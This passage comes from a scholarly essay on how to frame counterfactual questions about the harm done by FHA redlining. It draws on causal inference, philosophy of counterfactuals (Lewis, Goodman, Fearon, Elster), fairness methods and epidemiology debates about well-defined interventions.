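School funding per pupil qualifies, but a ZIP code does not, because it is only a label and no one can improve it as they can improve the schools or air in the area. The racial makeup of a ZIP code area also qualifies, but that of a district on a Home Owners' Loan Corporation map does not, because, according to Tang and colleagues, the mapmakers drew the districts around the race of their residents. Excluding it makes sense when measuring segregation, but anyone studying the maps themselves still needs a variable for each district's grade.

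Many causal models include an arrow from race to education, which stands in for school quality, neighbourhood wealth and much else. Tang and colleagues object that changing race in such a model does not show what would happen if someone changed the schools. They want models with separate layers for individuals and communities, so that researchers can intervene directly on a community's conditions. These models would also have to allow for feedback, because a rise in one family's income slightly changes the neighbourhood, which in turn affects everyone else there.

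Their evidence shows that circumstances differ a good deal among people of the same race and sex. In California, the median income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. But women with higher incomes can afford to live in less deprived areas, so the comparison does not show how much the areas affected income.

They also simulate a structural change using records from an American healthcare system. In these records, white women in richer areas had their first breast cancer screening several years earlier than white women in poorer areas. In the simulation, giving the poorer areas the richer areas' pattern raised early detections from 1,367 to 1,461 per 10,000 screenings. Tang and colleagues do not present this increase as an estimate of the harm from structural barriers. Treating it as one would require evidence that removing particular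 barriers would produce the richer areas' pattern.

### Keeping the mechanisms and changing the background

Another response to worries about modularity is to leave every mechanism unchanged. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) develops a formal method for this. In backtracking, the mechanisms stay fixed, and one reasons from the supposed change to what its earlier causes must have been like. An intervention instead overrides a mechanism and keeps the background conditions of the actual world.

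Their numerical example is easy to adapt to housing. Let X be hostility to Black buyers among real-estate professionals, Y the strictness of the FHA's rule, and Z segregation, with

X = u₁

Y = X + u₂

Z = X + Y + u₃

Suppose X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the background terms are 1, 1 and −1. We want to know how much segregation there would have been with a milder rule, Y = 1. An intervention leaves hostility at 1 and gives Z = 1. If we backtrack, we have to explain why the rule was milder. If FHA officials had been more open-minded than the industry (u₂ = 0), segregation would again be 1. If the industry had not been hostile (X = 0), segregation would be 0. If both had changed by half as much (X = 0.5, u₂ = 0.5), it would be 0.5.

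The method therefore gives no single answer until the researcher specifies how likely each change in the background was. For some suppositions, it gives no answer at all. For example, if the FHA's rule had copied the industry's views and nothing else had affected it, no change in the background could produce both a mild rule and a hostile industry.

A more serious limitation for questions about responsibility is that backtracking cannot always distinguish causes from symptoms. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that three models can give identical backtracking answers even though X causes Y in one, Y causes X in another, and a common cause produces both in the third. So a backtracking model might correctly imply that there would have been less segregation without redlining, even if racial hostility had caused both and redlining had contributed nothing to segregation. They recommend backtracking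 for tasks such as diagnosis and do not propose it as a replacement for interventions.

In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) use backtracking to study discrimination without imagining that anyone's race or sex had been different. Since they do not intervene, they need not assume modularity. They ask what would explain a different outcome for a person whose race and sex stay the same. In their example, an employer hires anyone who belongs to the majority group or has the right qualifications, so only minority applicants need the qualifications to get the job. This difference in opportunity is unfair, and researchers can also compare how much effort each applicant would need.

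We could apply this to the FHA by asking what a Black family in Baltimore would have needed to get an insured loan. Part of the answer would be a house somewhere like Morgan Park, and few such places existed. We would learn something about the injustice of the rule, but not what would have happened without it. If the model treats the rule as one of its mechanisms, backtracking keeps it in place along with all the others.

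The method also requires a moral judgement about which differences between people count as differences in opportunity. Bynum and colleagues tested four ways of predicting law students' grades, including one that guessed at random. When they counted admission test scores as part of a student's opportunity, none of the four met their standard of equality. Even random guessing could not equalise scores that already differed between racial groups. Meeting that standard would require changing whatever made the scores unequal, which is a change to a mechanism.

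### Stipulating a just world

In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) describe the world they want to compare with ours, so they don't have to predict an alternative history. In this "fictitious, normatively desired" world, protected characteristics such as race have no effect on the outcome, either directly or through factors such as education and income. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025), which develops the idea, makes explicit that people keep their race in this world.

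Before using the method, someone has to answer three moral or political questions: which characteristics to protect, what makes two people equal for the purpose at hand, and how their treatment should depend on it. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl think statisticians should not settle these questions alone.

Nobody has data from the stipulated world, so the researchers approximate it by adjusting real data, which they call warping. For example, if a non-white defendant's number of past offences is at the 70th percentile among non-white people of the same age, they replace it with the number at the 70th percentile among white people. In an illustration using American criminal records, warping lowered the predicted risk of reoffending for non-white defendants by about 9 percentage points on average, but raised it for 24 percent of them.

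The stipulated world is useful for deciding how to treat people now. A lender could use it to avoid penalising applicants for the effects of past injustice without first working out what the suburbs would have done in 1940. It is much less useful for measuring the harm done by redlining, because it removes the effects of covenants, wage discrimination and everything else along with those of redlining. In the housing model, housing disadvantage would be 0 if race had no effects, but removing redlining alone leaves it at 1.

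Warping also treats white people's actual circumstances as the standard. Bell and colleagues' objection to white comparison groups applies here, since both groups' positions would probably have been different without discriminatory housing programmes.

Stipulation doesn't remove the need for causal assumptions either. Bothmann and colleagues accept that income and place of residence might affect reoffending differently in the world they describe, which is similar to Lucas's point about parameters. They also say the method's practical value depends on removing some causal relationships "without modifying others", which is the modularity assumption again. Anyone who doubts that assumption for redlining has the same reason to doubt it here.

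## Which world without redlining is the question about?

In the model of housing and wealth, housing disadvantage falls to 0 if race has no effects at all, but only to 1 if redlining alone disappears. Several other histories also fit "if there had been no redlining". Anyone who makes a claim about a world without redlining has to choose among these histories or show that the choice makes no difference.

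### Four candidate worlds

Congress might never have founded the FHA. The agency might have existed but ignored race when it decided which loans to insure. Officials, lenders and white voters might have been less racist, so that nobody asked for a racial rule. Or the FHA might have repealed its rule in 1948, when the Supreme Court ended court enforcement of racial covenants.

An extension of the first lending model shows how much the answers can differ. As before, a typical Black family has $130,000 in wealth, minus $1,000 for each point of segregation. Suppose access to insured loans adds $20,000 to any family's wealth, and white families start from the same $130,000 but lose nothing through segregation. These numbers and the segregation levels in the table are invented.

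| World | Segregation | Black family's wealth | White family's wealth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual history | 70 | 60 | 150 | 90 |
| No FHA | 40 | 90 | 130 | 40 |
| Neutral FHA | 50 | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| Less racism | 20 | 130 | 150 | 20 |
| Repeal in 1948 | 65 | 75 | 150 | 75 |

Segregation is higher with a neutral FHA than with no FHA because cheap loans still help white families move to suburbs that use covenants and zoning to keep Black buyers out. With a repeal in 1948, many suburbs are already white by then, and Black families get only half the benefit of insured loans.

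Redlining therefore costs the typical Black family $30,000, $40,000, $70,000 or $15,000, depending on the comparison. The ranking of the worlds also depends on the measure. Black families are richer with a neutral FHA than with no FHA, but they are further behind white families, because white families lose their own cheap loans if the agency never exists.

### Which facts can stay the same?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked which facts we may combine with a supposition when we work out its consequences. He called a fact cotenable with a supposition if it could still have been true if the supposition had been. If we suppose that the FHA ignored race, we can presumably keep the fact that Baltimore had a large Black population, but we can't keep the fact that hardly any Black families there had FHA loans.

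Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, recommends this as the main test for counterfactuals about history. In one of his examples, some political scientists blame the First World War partly on a "cult of the offensive", European leaders' belief that the side that attacked first would have the advantage. They argue that without this belief, the great powers would have mobilised more slowly and the crisis of 1914 might have passed. Scott Sagan replied that purely defensive armies could not have made credible threats on behalf of their allies, which might have led to other wars. In Fearon's terms, Sagan denied that the rest of 1914 was cotenable with the absence of the cult.

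For redlining, the difficult facts are the ones the FHA helped to sustain. White buyers already expected house values to fall when Black families moved in before 1934, but the FHA gave that belief official support, so we can't assume the belief would have been as strong in 1950 under a neutral agency. The same goes for covenants, which existed before the FHA but were recommended in its manual.

Goodman noticed that explaining counterfactuals by cotenability is circular. To decide whether covenants are cotenable with a neutral FHA, we have to know whether people would still have written them under a neutral FHA, which is another counterfactual. So cotenability cannot define what makes counterfactuals true. It can still help historians, because the smaller question is often easier to answer. The covenants of the 1920s are good evidence that developers did not need the FHA's encouragement, but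 no comparable evidence bears directly on how wealthy Black families would be today under a neutral FHA.

### Lewis's small miracle

On David Lewis's analysis, a counterfactual is true if some world where both its parts hold is more similar to ours than any world where the "if" part holds and the "then" part does not. Kit Fine objected with the example "If President Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust." This seems true, yet a world where the signal fails and life goes on is much more like ours than a world in ruins.

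Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, answered by working out what kind of similarity would give the right result. Suppose the laws of nature are deterministic. In one world, a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain just before the fatal moment, against those laws, and everything afterwards obeys them. The missiles launch. In another world no law is ever broken, but then the whole past has to be different. In another, a second small miracle stops the signal, though Nixon's fingerprints and memories remain. In the last, an enormous miracle also removes every trace. Lewis wanted the world with the single small miracle to count as closest, which requires these priorities, in descending order:

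1. Avoid big, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Match actual history exactly over as much of space and time as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity.

On this ranking, the past stays as it was until shortly before the change, which normally rules out backtracking. Lewis gives the example of two friends, Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. If Jim asked Jack for help today, we would normally conclude that Jack would refuse, because he is still angry. But we could also backtrack and reason that Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, perhaps there would have been no quarrel and Jack would help. Lewis thinks a conversation can sometimes make backtracking appropriate, but that we soon return to the usual reasoning.

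If we reason that the FHA would have ignored race only if its officials and their allies had been less prejudiced, we are imagining a different world, where employers and teachers may be less prejudiced too. Lewis's standard reading avoids this backtracking by keeping the prejudice and changing the rule. Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that Lewis's ranking of worlds often fails to rule out backtracking, because of how irreversible physical processes work. A historian can avoid that problem by stipulating that the earlier past stays the same.

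A small departure is harder to identify for a policy that many people wanted. Nixon's decision needed a change in only one brain. If a typist had accidentally left the racial clauses out of the FHA's manual, the departure would have been tiny, but the officials who wanted the clauses would have put them back. Changing the minds of all the relevant officials, lenders and builders on the same morning might have kept the clauses out, but it would take a separate miracle in each person's head, the kind of departure Lewis most wanted to avoid. A better candidate is one small change a few months earlier that put somebody with different views in charge of the drafting. This gives up a little of the exact match with history, and it might still fail if Congress or the lenders overruled the new official.

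The answer depends a lot on how long the rule has to be absent. Lewis's simplest procedure keeps the past fixed, makes the change, and lets the laws of nature determine what follows. This works for suppositions about a particular time but, as Lewis admits, not for "If kangaroos had no tails". "If there had been no redlining" has some of the same difficulty because it covers more than thirty years. A supposition about the 1938 manual is easier to assess, but the rule might have returned in 1939.

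Kasirzadeh and Smart warn that the same counterfactual can be true on one way of ranking worlds by similarity and false on another. For example, redlining returns within weeks in the typist version but may never begin in the version with the new official.

### Elster's objection to Fogel

In the 1960s the economic historian Robert Fogel argued that without railroads the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century. Part of the dispute was over whether Americans would then have invented the internal combustion engine earlier. The political theorist Jon Elster thought this question made no sense, because answering it would take a theory of invention strong enough to predict the engine, and such a theory would surely also predict the railroads. As our theory of a society improves, more of its history looks inevitable, and there are fewer alternatives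 we can suppose without contradicting the theory.

Fearon replies that whether a cause had to occur has no direct bearing on what it caused. An event can be fully explained by earlier events and still explain later ones. A critic of a counterfactual has to show that its "if" part would have brought other changes that affected the outcome, not just that the "if" part could not have happened.

Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, gives the example of a colony of bacteria that doubles every hour, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. At that rate, there could not have been 8,000 at the third count, but if there had been, there would obviously have been 16,000 an hour later.

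Elster's dilemma is therefore a problem mainly for people who want both a strong theory and a supposition that could really have come true. This includes some sceptics about redlining. Suppose a sceptic argues that white demand for segregation was so strong that covenants would have replaced the FHA's rule. Demand that strong would also have made the rule very hard to avoid. The sceptic can remove the rule by a miracle and ask what the demand would have led to next, but can't also present a neutral FHA as a realistic alternative that officials passed up. Under a weaker theory, white demand would have made some racial barrier likely without determining which. The FHA could then have been neutral, but it is also less certain that covenants would have replaced the rule completely.

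The dilemma barely affects some claims. To predict that a family with a cheap 20-year loan could buy a house sooner, an economist needs a theory of household budgets, and that theory does not imply that the FHA had to discriminate.

### Rewriting as little history as possible

Fearon expects specific policy decisions to pass the cotenability test more easily than large causes such as nationalism, because records often show that leaders considered other options. In 1996, the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed a similar rule that a counterfactual should alter as few well-established historical facts as possible. They meant it to exclude scenarios such as Napoleon having missiles.

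Historians' way of choosing a counterfactual resembles Lewis's ranking, but *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments and Singular Causal Analysis in History* explains that historians want to know what would have made the change likely, whereas Lewis lets a miracle bring it about. Yuen Foong Khong, for instance, asked what would have happened if Britain had confronted Hitler in 1938. Neville Chamberlain believed too firmly in appeasement for a sudden change of mind to be likely, so Khong looked for other people who could plausibly have been prime minister. He found three known opponents of appeasement: Anthony Eden, Duff Cooper and Winston Churchill.

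Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein used the same standard to reject some historians' claim that Nikita Khrushchev would not have sent missiles to Cuba if President Kennedy had shown more resolve beforehand. They argue that Kennedy had no reason to issue an early warning, since he did not suspect that missiles were coming and elections were still months away. They also point out that Khrushchev's response to an American attack would have depended on whether it was a limited air strike or an invasion that killed tens of thousands. In causal inference, the assumption that such differences do not matter is called the consistency assumption.

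Virmajoki argues that minimal rewriting is not always required. The actual state of affairs helps to explain an outcome even if the change that would have altered it is far-fetched. The rule is useful because we usually have better evidence about small changes, and it suits people who want to show that history could easily have gone another way. Levy (2015) similarly separates "plausible world" counterfactuals from "miracle" ones, which need no account of how the alternative arose, in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*. Levy finds miracles useful for tracing the implications of a theory, but prefers plausible worlds for explaining particular events.

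### Testing the rule on the FHA's manual

Following Khong, we can ask whether anyone could plausibly have drafted a neutral manual. There is some evidence that they could. The racial rule came from how FHA staff read the phrase "economically sound", so a neutral manual would not have needed a different law. Another federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, was already refinancing Black homeowners' mortgages in Baltimore. And under a neutral manual, underwriters could have handled risk as savings and loan associations did, with larger down payments or shorter terms.

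But the corporation was rescuing existing borrowers, which doesn't show that an agency insuring new loans would have viewed risk the same way. The FHA was already avoiding Black neighbourhoods in 1935 and 1936, so deleting a few clauses from the 1938 edition would have come too late. Its staff held the same beliefs about race and house values as much of the real-estate industry. By Lebow and Stein's standard, a historian would want evidence that somebody with influence at the FHA had a reason to choose neutrality, such as an early draft without the clauses or a memorandum objecting to them.

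Strictly applied, the rule also favours a much smaller change than a neutral manual. The FHA could have treated every stable Black neighbourhood as it treated Morgan Park, while still refusing to insure loans on mixed blocks. But if the agency had kept its preference for new housing, most Black families would have gained little, because white developers built almost nothing new for them.

Changing as little history as possible can pick out a world with slightly less redlining when the question was about a world with none. It makes more sense to decide first what has to be absent, and then to change as little else as possible. This rule can help us choose between ways of getting a neutral Federal Housing Administration (FHA), but we can't use it to determine whether the question was about a neutral FHA or a less racist country.

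Levy also advises that counterfactuals should make fairly short-term predictions and allow for people whose strategic responses might return history to its old course. A claim about who would have had mortgages in Baltimore in 1940 meets the first condition much better than a claim about wealth today. To meet the second, a historian would have to consider how white homeowners and suburban governments would have responded to a neutral FHA.

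### Counterfactuals contrary to social fact

Bernstein, in *Social Dependence*, doubts that Lewis's ranking suits claims about society. Bernstein calls a counterfactual "countersocial" when its "if" clause contradicts a social fact. Many of Bernstein's examples concern one person's race or gender, but others concern policies. One is about what gay people would have experienced in the American military if "Don't Ask, Don't Tell" had stayed in force.

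To work out whether someone would have overslept without an alarm, we change one setting on a clock and keep the rest of the evening the same. To assess Bernstein's example, the claim that El Paso would be wealthier if Mexican Americans were treated like French Americans, we have to change how a great many people behave towards one another. Lewis ranks possible worlds by their laws of nature and how closely they match ours physically, but Bernstein finds it unclear how much of the physical world we would have to hold fixed to keep a particular part of the social world.

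A counterfactual can also change too little. Commentators often called Barack Obama "articulate" during the 2008 presidential campaign. Bernstein argues that to ask whether they would have done so if he had not been Black, we have to vary things like his name and his political roots on the South Side of Chicago, not just his skin colour. Similarly, an FHA whose manual never mentioned race but whose underwriters all still avoided Black neighbourhoods would hardly count as an FHA without redlining.

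Bernstein's criticism weakens Lewis's four priorities more than his general analysis. Lewis intended the priorities for one standard reading and accepted that other contexts call for other kinds of similarity. Bernstein holds that the speaker's intentions and the context help determine what to vary and what to hold fixed, but does not offer a replacement ranking.

Context often shows which world without redlining a question is about. A historian who blames FHA officials for their choices is asking about a world with a neutral FHA, because the officials could have created one. An economist who doubts that the government should have insured mortgages at all may be asking about a world with no FHA. Someone who asks what an earlier reform would have achieved is asking about a world where redlining began and then stopped. The less racist country suits questions about the total harm of racism,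 but, like a stipulated just world, it removes too much else to measure the harm of redlining alone.

Bernstein also argues that some countersocial claims require worlds that could not have existed, because traits such as gender may be essential to who a person is. Questions about redlining do not seem to require such worlds, because the FHA would still have been the same agency with a different underwriting rule.

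### Rival pictures of a fair world

People who agree that the comparison should be with a fair society can still disagree about what that society would look like. *Caused by Race or Caused by Racism?* draws on disability studies to argue that different understandings of a social group lead to different definitions of fairness, and so to systematically different estimates of causal effects. If a wheelchair user cannot get into a library, we could compare the situation with one where this person can walk up the steps, or with one where the library has a ramp. The first comparison attributes the exclusion to the person's body and the second to the building.

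A particular concern in the paper is assimilation, where a model treats it as progress when a minority becomes more like the majority, even if racism forced the change. A fair city might have Black and white families spread evenly across every suburb. It might also be one where many Black families choose to live near one another, and their houses gain value as quickly as anyone else's because lenders and buyers treat the area like any other.

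Suppose a segregation index is 70 in the actual city and would have been 20 in the evenly spread city and 55 in the other, with Black families equally wealthy in both. Injustice then accounts for 50 points of segregation if the actual city is compared with the first and 15 if it is compared with the second, although the loss of wealth is the same. A researcher who counts every departure from an even spread as damage has assumed that the first comparison is the right one.

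Evidence about where Black families wanted to live would help to choose between the two, but it has limits. A family in 1940 might have preferred a Black neighbourhood because their friends and church were there, or because they feared violence elsewhere. Only the first reason would clearly still apply in a fair city.

### Claims that hold in every candidate world

If a claim is true in every reasonable candidate world, nobody has to choose among them. A candidate is reasonable if it removes the practice, keeps only facts that could have survived the removal, and fits some purpose the speaker might have. A world where Congress replaces the FHA with another agency that has the same racial rule does not qualify, because it still contains redlining. People who use this test need to defend their list of reasonable worlds, since leaving out one where the claim is false makes the claim look better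 supported than it is.

One claim is that, without redlining, white families in 1955 would have had a smaller advantage over Black families in getting FHA-insured mortgages. With no FHA, neither group could have had one. With a neutral FHA, white families would probably still have had an advantage, because they had higher incomes and private lenders could still discriminate, but the FHA's own refusals would not have added to it. In a less racist country, the advantage would have been smaller still. If redlining had been repealed in 1948, Black families would have had seven years to apply under the new rule, so the claim would also hold if the FHA's staff obeyed it. With that condition, this modest claim holds in all four worlds, and it doesn't depend on how the suburbs would have responded.

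The more familiar claim, that more Black families would have owned their homes, does not pass. It is probably true if the FHA had been neutral, since it would have offered them smaller down payments and longer terms. It is much less certain if there had been no FHA. The agency's loans helped white families move to the suburbs, and Black buyers bought some of the city houses they left. Without those loans, fewer houses might have come up for sale, and fewer Black families might have owned one. A historian can fix the claim by adding "if the FHA had insured loans without regard to race", and then look for evidence about how many Black families would have qualified and how many private lenders would have accepted them.

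## How exactly must the removal be described?

A historian who adds "if the FHA had insured loans without regard to race" has specified one way to remove redlining, but the agency could have become neutral in several ways. It could have deleted the racial clauses from its manual and changed nothing else, or deleted them and then demanded larger down payments in neighbourhoods its underwriters disliked. Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, have argued for years about how much of this detail a causal question needs, with obesity as their standard example.

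### Losing weight by diet, surgery or illness

Suppose a study reports that obesity causes 100,000 deaths a year. This seems to mean that 100,000 fewer people would die each year if nobody were obese. In 2008 the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman objected that the number of deaths prevented would depend on how people lost weight, since exercise, dieting and liposuction have different effects on health.

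In an invented example, obese people in two towns have a 10 percent chance of dying within ten years. For people who used to be obese, the chance is 8 percent if they dieted, 10 percent if they had liposuction, and 20 percent if they lost weight because they were ill.

| | Dieted | Had liposuction | Were ill | Average risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 80% | 10% | 10% | 9.4% |
| Second town | 40% | 20% | 40% | 13.2% |

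Losing weight appears to prevent deaths in the first town and cause them in the second, even though each method of losing weight has the same effect in both towns. "The effect of obesity" here averages the effects of these methods, so it depends on how common each one is.

Let Y be a person's actual outcome and Y(x) the outcome that person would have under treatment x. The consistency assumption is that Y(x) = Y for everyone who actually had treatment x, however they came to have it. Benmarhnia, Hajat and Kaufman (2021) explain in *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* that the treatment must therefore be defined precisely enough that any variation the definition still allows would make no difference to the outcome.

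"Not redlined" covers at least as much variation as "not obese". Morgan Park in Baltimore escaped redlining because it was prosperous, isolated and entirely Black. Many white suburbs escaped it because covenants kept Black families out. A mixed block in Baltimore could have escaped it if the FHA had ignored race. Most people who ask about redlining have the mixed block in mind, but most of the real neighbourhoods a researcher classes as "not redlined" will be of the other kinds, such as Morgan Park and the white suburbs. Later house prices in those neighbourhoods are poor evidence of what insured loans would have done for the mixed block.

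### How much detail is enough?

On the strict view, there is little point in estimating the effect of a vague intervention, because the effect is vague too. Hernán argued that scientists could not relate such an estimate to a mechanism, that policymakers could not turn it into a programme, and that it would be better to study exercise or diet.

Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, reply that exercise has the same defect. An hour of exercise a day could mean running, cycling or boxing, which may affect mortality differently. Running could mean sprinting or middle-distance running, and sprints can be 100 or 200 metres long. If researchers had to settle every question like this before asking what running does, they could never start. They also often learn which differences matter only by studying the effects.

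Some differences don't matter much. Drugs lower blood pressure by several mechanisms, but Vandenbroucke and colleagues point out that patients generally benefit whichever drug they take. This is a good argument against demanding complete precision, but not against the consistency assumption, which holds approximately here. The regress also stops once the remaining differences have little effect on the outcome.

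By that standard, we need to say what down payments underwriters would have required, because many Black families could have afforded 10 percent of a house's price but not 30 percent. We can leave open whether an FHA director or a president ordered the agency to ignore race, as long as underwriters would have obeyed either one.

### Does the strict view rule out racism as a cause?

Vandenbroucke and colleagues think the strict school also accepts only interventions that people could carry out. That would be a serious restriction. High cholesterol caused heart disease before anyone had a drug to lower it, and researchers had reason to look for such a drug because they already regarded cholesterol as a cause.

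Krieger and Davey Smith express a similar fear about racism in their 2016 article *The tale wagged by the DAG*. They quote several researchers who doubt that race can be treated as a cause because nobody can change a person's race. Krieger and Davey Smith think this doubt starts from the wrong question, and write that "the relevant counterfactual pertains to racism, not 'race'". They argue that racial categories depend on relations between groups, as "master" and "slave" do, so changing the relations would change the categories and what they mean for people's health.

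Their example is the end of Jim Crow, the laws that enforced segregation in the American South until the mid-1960s. They cite studies finding that abolition reduced the gap in infant mortality between Black and white Americans, even after accounting for anti-poverty programmes, new public health insurance and hospital desegregation. This is good evidence that people can remove a racist institution and that researchers can study the results. But the studies concern the repeal of particular laws at a particular time, which is much more specific than an absence of racism.

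Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017) answer both sets of critics in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, saying that an intervention should be specific but need not be feasible, unless the study is meant to guide an imminent policy decision. Nobody can stop an embryo from inheriting a harmful mutation in the BRCA1 gene, which raises the risk of breast cancer. But we know well enough what it would mean for an embryo not to have inherited it, with its other genes and surroundings unchanged.

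Daniel and colleagues find it much harder to say what it would mean for a group of white people to have been Afro-Caribbean. Would they have had different genes? Would their own parents have brought them up, or an Afro-Caribbean family, and how similar would that family have been to their own? Daniel and colleagues think epidemiologists seldom need the answers. Epidemiologists usually want to describe inequalities and find ways to reduce them, to learn whether a treatment works differently in different groups, or to measure the effects of racism. To measure the effects of racism, they would imagine a change in how other people perceive someone's race.

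Daniel and colleagues go further and say that interventions on racism have none of the specification problems that interventions on race have. That is plausible for a single decision, such as an appraiser's judgement of one house, but not for a whole society. "No racism" could mean that officials stopped discriminating, that nobody held racist beliefs, or that the effects of past discrimination had also disappeared. Removing the FHA's written rule is easier to specify than an intervention on race or on racism in general.

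The amount of detail needed also depends on the claim. Daniel and colleagues distinguish saying that something causes a disease from saying that it raises the risk by 20 percent. The second claim requires a much clearer account of the alternative. In *FACEing reality*, their 2017 reply to commentators, Krieger and Davey Smith welcome the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's concession that when an exposure has many components, researchers may sometimes have to give up on a precise figure and speak only of evidence that it is a cause. A historian could likewise have good grounds for saying that redlining made Black families poorer without being able to say by how much.

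### Dong's criterion

Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, proposes a test with two parts. An intervention on a cause is well-defined for a particular study if:

1. The effect itself is reasonably definite. If we could change the cause without affecting the outcome in any other way, the outcome would change by a determinate amount.
2. Researchers can use the intervention they actually have, real or hypothetical, to work out that effect, directly or indirectly.

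The test is useful because it separates problems that need different remedies. Total cholesterol fails the first part when the outcome is heart disease, because it combines one kind that promotes the disease with another that protects against it. Two patients with the same total can therefore face very different risks. The remedy is to measure the two kinds separately. A redlining score that added up a neighbourhood's refusals by the FHA and by private lenders would have the same flaw if the two kinds of refusal did different amounts of harm.

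Dong thinks race also fails the first part, in this case because people disagree about what race is. If a person's race depends by definition on their ancestors' race, changing a girl's race means changing her parents' race too; otherwise, her parents' race can stay the same. Better measurement would not settle the disagreement, so Dong advises researchers to avoid race as a causal variable unless they can remove the ambiguity.

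Exercise is different because it affects mortality in other ways besides reducing weight, so an exercise programme is a clumsy tool for measuring the effect of weight. Dong argues that Hernán and Taubman showed only that the available tools are clumsy. The effect of obesity itself might still be definite, and researchers might be able to subtract the side effects. Suppose a programme lowers the risk of death by 4 percentage points, but by 1.5 points among people whose weight stays the same. If the two effects are additive, losing weight accounts for the other 2.5. In the two towns, illness presumably caused some of the deaths among people who had lost weight because of it, and a researcher who knew how many could remove those deaths from the comparison.

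The Fair Housing Act banned discrimination by landlords and sellers as well as by lenders, so a rise in Black home ownership after 1968 could have come from any of these changes. This makes the effect of the lending ban harder to estimate, but "the effect of lending discrimination" is still a meaningful phrase.

Dong adds that an intervention can be well-defined for one outcome and ill-defined for another. An instruction to FHA underwriters to ignore race from 1935 onward, with the same down payments for everyone, is probably specific enough for a question about who had insured mortgages in 1940. For a question about wealth today, we would also have to say whether the instruction stayed in force and how Congress responded to it.

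### White Americans as the comparison group

Some researchers compare Black Americans with white Americans instead of describing the alternative. Wien and colleagues found that articles on structural racism often used white people as the comparison group. Bell and colleagues argue that researchers who do this only answer the question "What would happen if Black people were treated as white?", because white Americans benefit from the same system. They cite research in which white Americans with the least education had more wealth than Black Americans with the most.

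The invented figures for a world with no FHA help show the difference. Of the actual $90,000 wealth gap between typical Black and white families, $30,000 came from Black families' losses through the agency's policies, $20,000 came from white families' gains, and $40,000 would have existed anyway. A researcher who used white families' wealth to estimate what Black families would have had without the FHA's discrimination would count the whole $90,000 as Black families' loss, three times what they lost.

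Some studies instead estimate the health gap that would remain if Black people's living conditions matched those of white people. Benmarhnia and colleagues describe a version for air pollution, which VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson developed. It estimates the gap that would remain if Black residents breathed air as clean as white residents breathe, without supposing that anyone's race changed. Bell and colleagues prefer this to imagining that Black people were white, but they object that white Americans' conditions are partly a product of racial advantage, so not everyone could have them.

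That objection applies to mortgages if credit is limited. Imagine a city with 9,000 white families and 1,000 Black families, where the FHA insures 1,800 loans, all to white families, so 20 percent of white families get one. Giving Black families the same rate would take 200 more loans. If the FHA could insure only 1,800 in total, equal treatment would give both groups a rate of 18 percent, and white families would have 180 fewer loans. The phrase "if Black families had had the same access to credit as white families" could describe either case.

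Bell and colleagues recommend more comparisons among Black Americans, such as between residents of segregated and unsegregated neighbourhoods, or between people born in the United States and immigrants from countries without a white supremacist hierarchy. These comparisons avoid treating white people as unexposed. But immigrants may be unusually healthy or ambitious, and Black residents of less segregated areas still live with American racism, so the comparisons show the effects of more or less exposure rather than of no exposure.

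### Is "if racism did not exist" specific enough?

Nancy Krieger instead proposes a comparison with a world where racism did not exist. This has a clear advantage over using white Americans as the standard, because it lets both groups' circumstances change. But it fails the first part of Dong's test, at least when the question is how much harm racism does.

One difficulty is specifying when racism is removed. In the model of housing and wealth, housing disadvantage was 3 and wealth disadvantage was 4. Suppose racism causes redlining and everything else that directly reduces Black families' wealth, such as lower wages. If racism had never existed, both disadvantages would be 0. If it stopped suddenly, Black families would still have less wealth to spend on housing, so housing disadvantage would be 2 in the first round and 1 in the second. "If racism did not exist" could describe any of these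 cases, so we would need a date to choose between them.

The other difficulty comes from Krieger and Davey Smith's own account of race. If racial categories depend on unequal relations between groups, a society that never had racism might not divide people into Black and white. Researchers could still follow the people whom American institutions actually classified as Black, but they could not assume that those people would have shared a social position as a group.

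Krieger's comparison is best understood as a template. Researchers can still let both groups' circumstances change, but they have to replace "racism" with a particular practice and a date. "If the FHA had ignored race from 1935" fits the template, and so does the repeal of Jim Crow. Neither measures the total harm of racism, which is still reasonable to want to know. To measure it, a researcher has to say what would replace each racist practice, and the answer will depend heavily on those choices.

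### Cartwright's impostors

Even a fully specified intervention may be impossible for any government to carry out. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright considers this a serious defect. In *Counterfactuals in Economics* (Cartwright, 2007), she uses "genuine" for the counterfactuals people need to plan or evaluate a policy. She calls many of the counterfactuals in economic theory "impostors" because they describe a change that real policies almost never produce. She makes a similar complaint about Pearl's interventions, because real policies rarely work by "a precise incision".

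Cartwright borrows an example from the economist Stephen LeRoy. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis, or blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis too. Suppose the pill adds 1 unit of risk and pregnancy adds 3, and we ask how much the risk would rise for a woman on the pill if she became pregnant. It would rise by 2 if she became pregnant because she stopped taking the pill, but by 3 if she became pregnant while still taking it. Cartwright calls a question "implementation-neutral" if its answer is the same however the change comes about. This question is not, so we have to specify whether she stopped taking the pill.

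Cartwright also criticises a rule in Pearl's theory, which implies that forcing a variable to take the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. If a bank already lent to Black families on equal terms, then by Pearl's rule, forcing it to do so would have no effect. But a real law requiring this might bring inspections and paperwork, and the bank might respond by making fewer loans to everyone.

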